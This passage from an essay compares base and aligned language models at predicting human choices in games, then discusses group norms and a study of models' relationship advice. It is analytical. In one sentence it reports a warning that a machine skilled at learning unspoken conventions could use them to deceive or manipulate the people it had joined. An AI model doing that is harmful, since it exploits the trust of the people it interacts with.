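| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

In repeated games, base models predicted human choices better than aligned models in 213 comparisons and worse in 22. These counts exclude pairs in which both models predicted badly or either gave too little probability to the relevant words. The comparisons aren't independent, because many involve closely related models, but the result is too lopsided for that to matter much. Base models still won by about five to one when both models received prompts in the same format, so the format doesn't explain the result. In bargaining and negotiation, telling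 the models to predict what a human would do didn't help the aligned models.

The aligned models did better where there was no history, as in the one-shot games, the lotteries, and even the first round of bargaining, negotiation and persuasion. In bargaining they led by 61 to 32 in the first round but lost by 82 to 4 in later rounds.

Shapira and colleagues attribute this to a "normative bias". Human raters reward answers that are cooperative, fair and socially appropriate, so training shifts a model towards behaviour that people endorse. In repeated games, however, people bluff and retaliate. As further evidence, they report that in one-shot games the aligned models' predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium than the base models' were (a correlation of 0.41 against 0.28). In a Nash equilibrium, no player could do better by changing only her own strategy.

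This evidence doesn't quite fit the explanation, because the Nash equilibrium is a standard for self-interested players and can be unfair or uncooperative. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, both players betray each other in equilibrium, and a rater who liked cooperation wouldn't reward that. The results may instead show that aligned models give textbook answers, which are "normative" in the economist's sense.

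These results also fit a more mundane explanation. Base models are trained only to continue text, and from the second round onwards they have a record of play to continue. Further training may weaken their ability to do this without making them more likely to expect good behaviour. Because the two models in each pair differ only in their later training, the experiment is good evidence that this training changes how well a model predicts people. It doesn't show which part of the training is responsible or why, and Shapira and colleagues accept that they can't rule out every alternative. The human players also faced language models rather than other people, though they either didn't know this or weren't sure.

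The glubbing experiment and the games both concern the difference between what people do and what would be good, correct or approved. Neither involves a group that punishes people for breaking its rules. A model could therefore predict every choice in the games and still be unable to tell which behaviour a new community requires.

### What a group enforces and what one ought to do

Suppose a better model passed Wynn's test perfectly. After seeing a few messages met with silence, it would conclude that messages in this group must contain a lightning bolt and may contain stars. Although that conclusion uses the word "must", it reports a norm. It is true if the group shuns messages without lightning bolts, and someone could confirm it by sending a few.

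The newcomer has a reason to comply, since that is how it gets answers to its questions. But this is only the "should" of Black's chess move, which depends on having a goal, and it would apply whatever the group required. Similarly, learning the duelling code taught a gentleman how to stay welcome at his club, but not whether he ought to duel. Wynn and colleagues warn that a machine good at learning unspoken conventions could use them to deceive or manipulate the people it had joined.

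Researchers could test whether a model distinguishes enforcement from endorsement by asking about each separately. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) asks models what observers would do about a violation and what they should do. A model that always gave the same answer to both questions would probably be confusing the two. Different answers wouldn't prove that the model had made a moral judgment, since its "should" might only report a norm.

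A study of relationship advice shows why it matters which of the two we test for. *Recognition Without Authorization* (Van Nuenen, 2026) compared four inexpensive models with the most popular comments on 11,565 posts in a Reddit forum. The models recognised many of the same problems as the commenters and used terms such as "red flags" about as often. But on posts about abuse or safety threats, when the commenters strongly agreed, the models recommended leaving only about half as often as the commenters did.

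Forum members upvote firm advice, so a newcomer with perfect normative competence would learn to write "leave". The models saw only the posts, so they could not have learned this. Learning it would not have made their advice right, either. Van Nuenen treats the forum as a baseline for comparison rather than a moral standard, and points out that its members assume people have the money to leave and somewhere to go. The models may well have been too timid about abuse, but vote counts can't show this because they don't measure how much danger each person was in or what would happen if she left.
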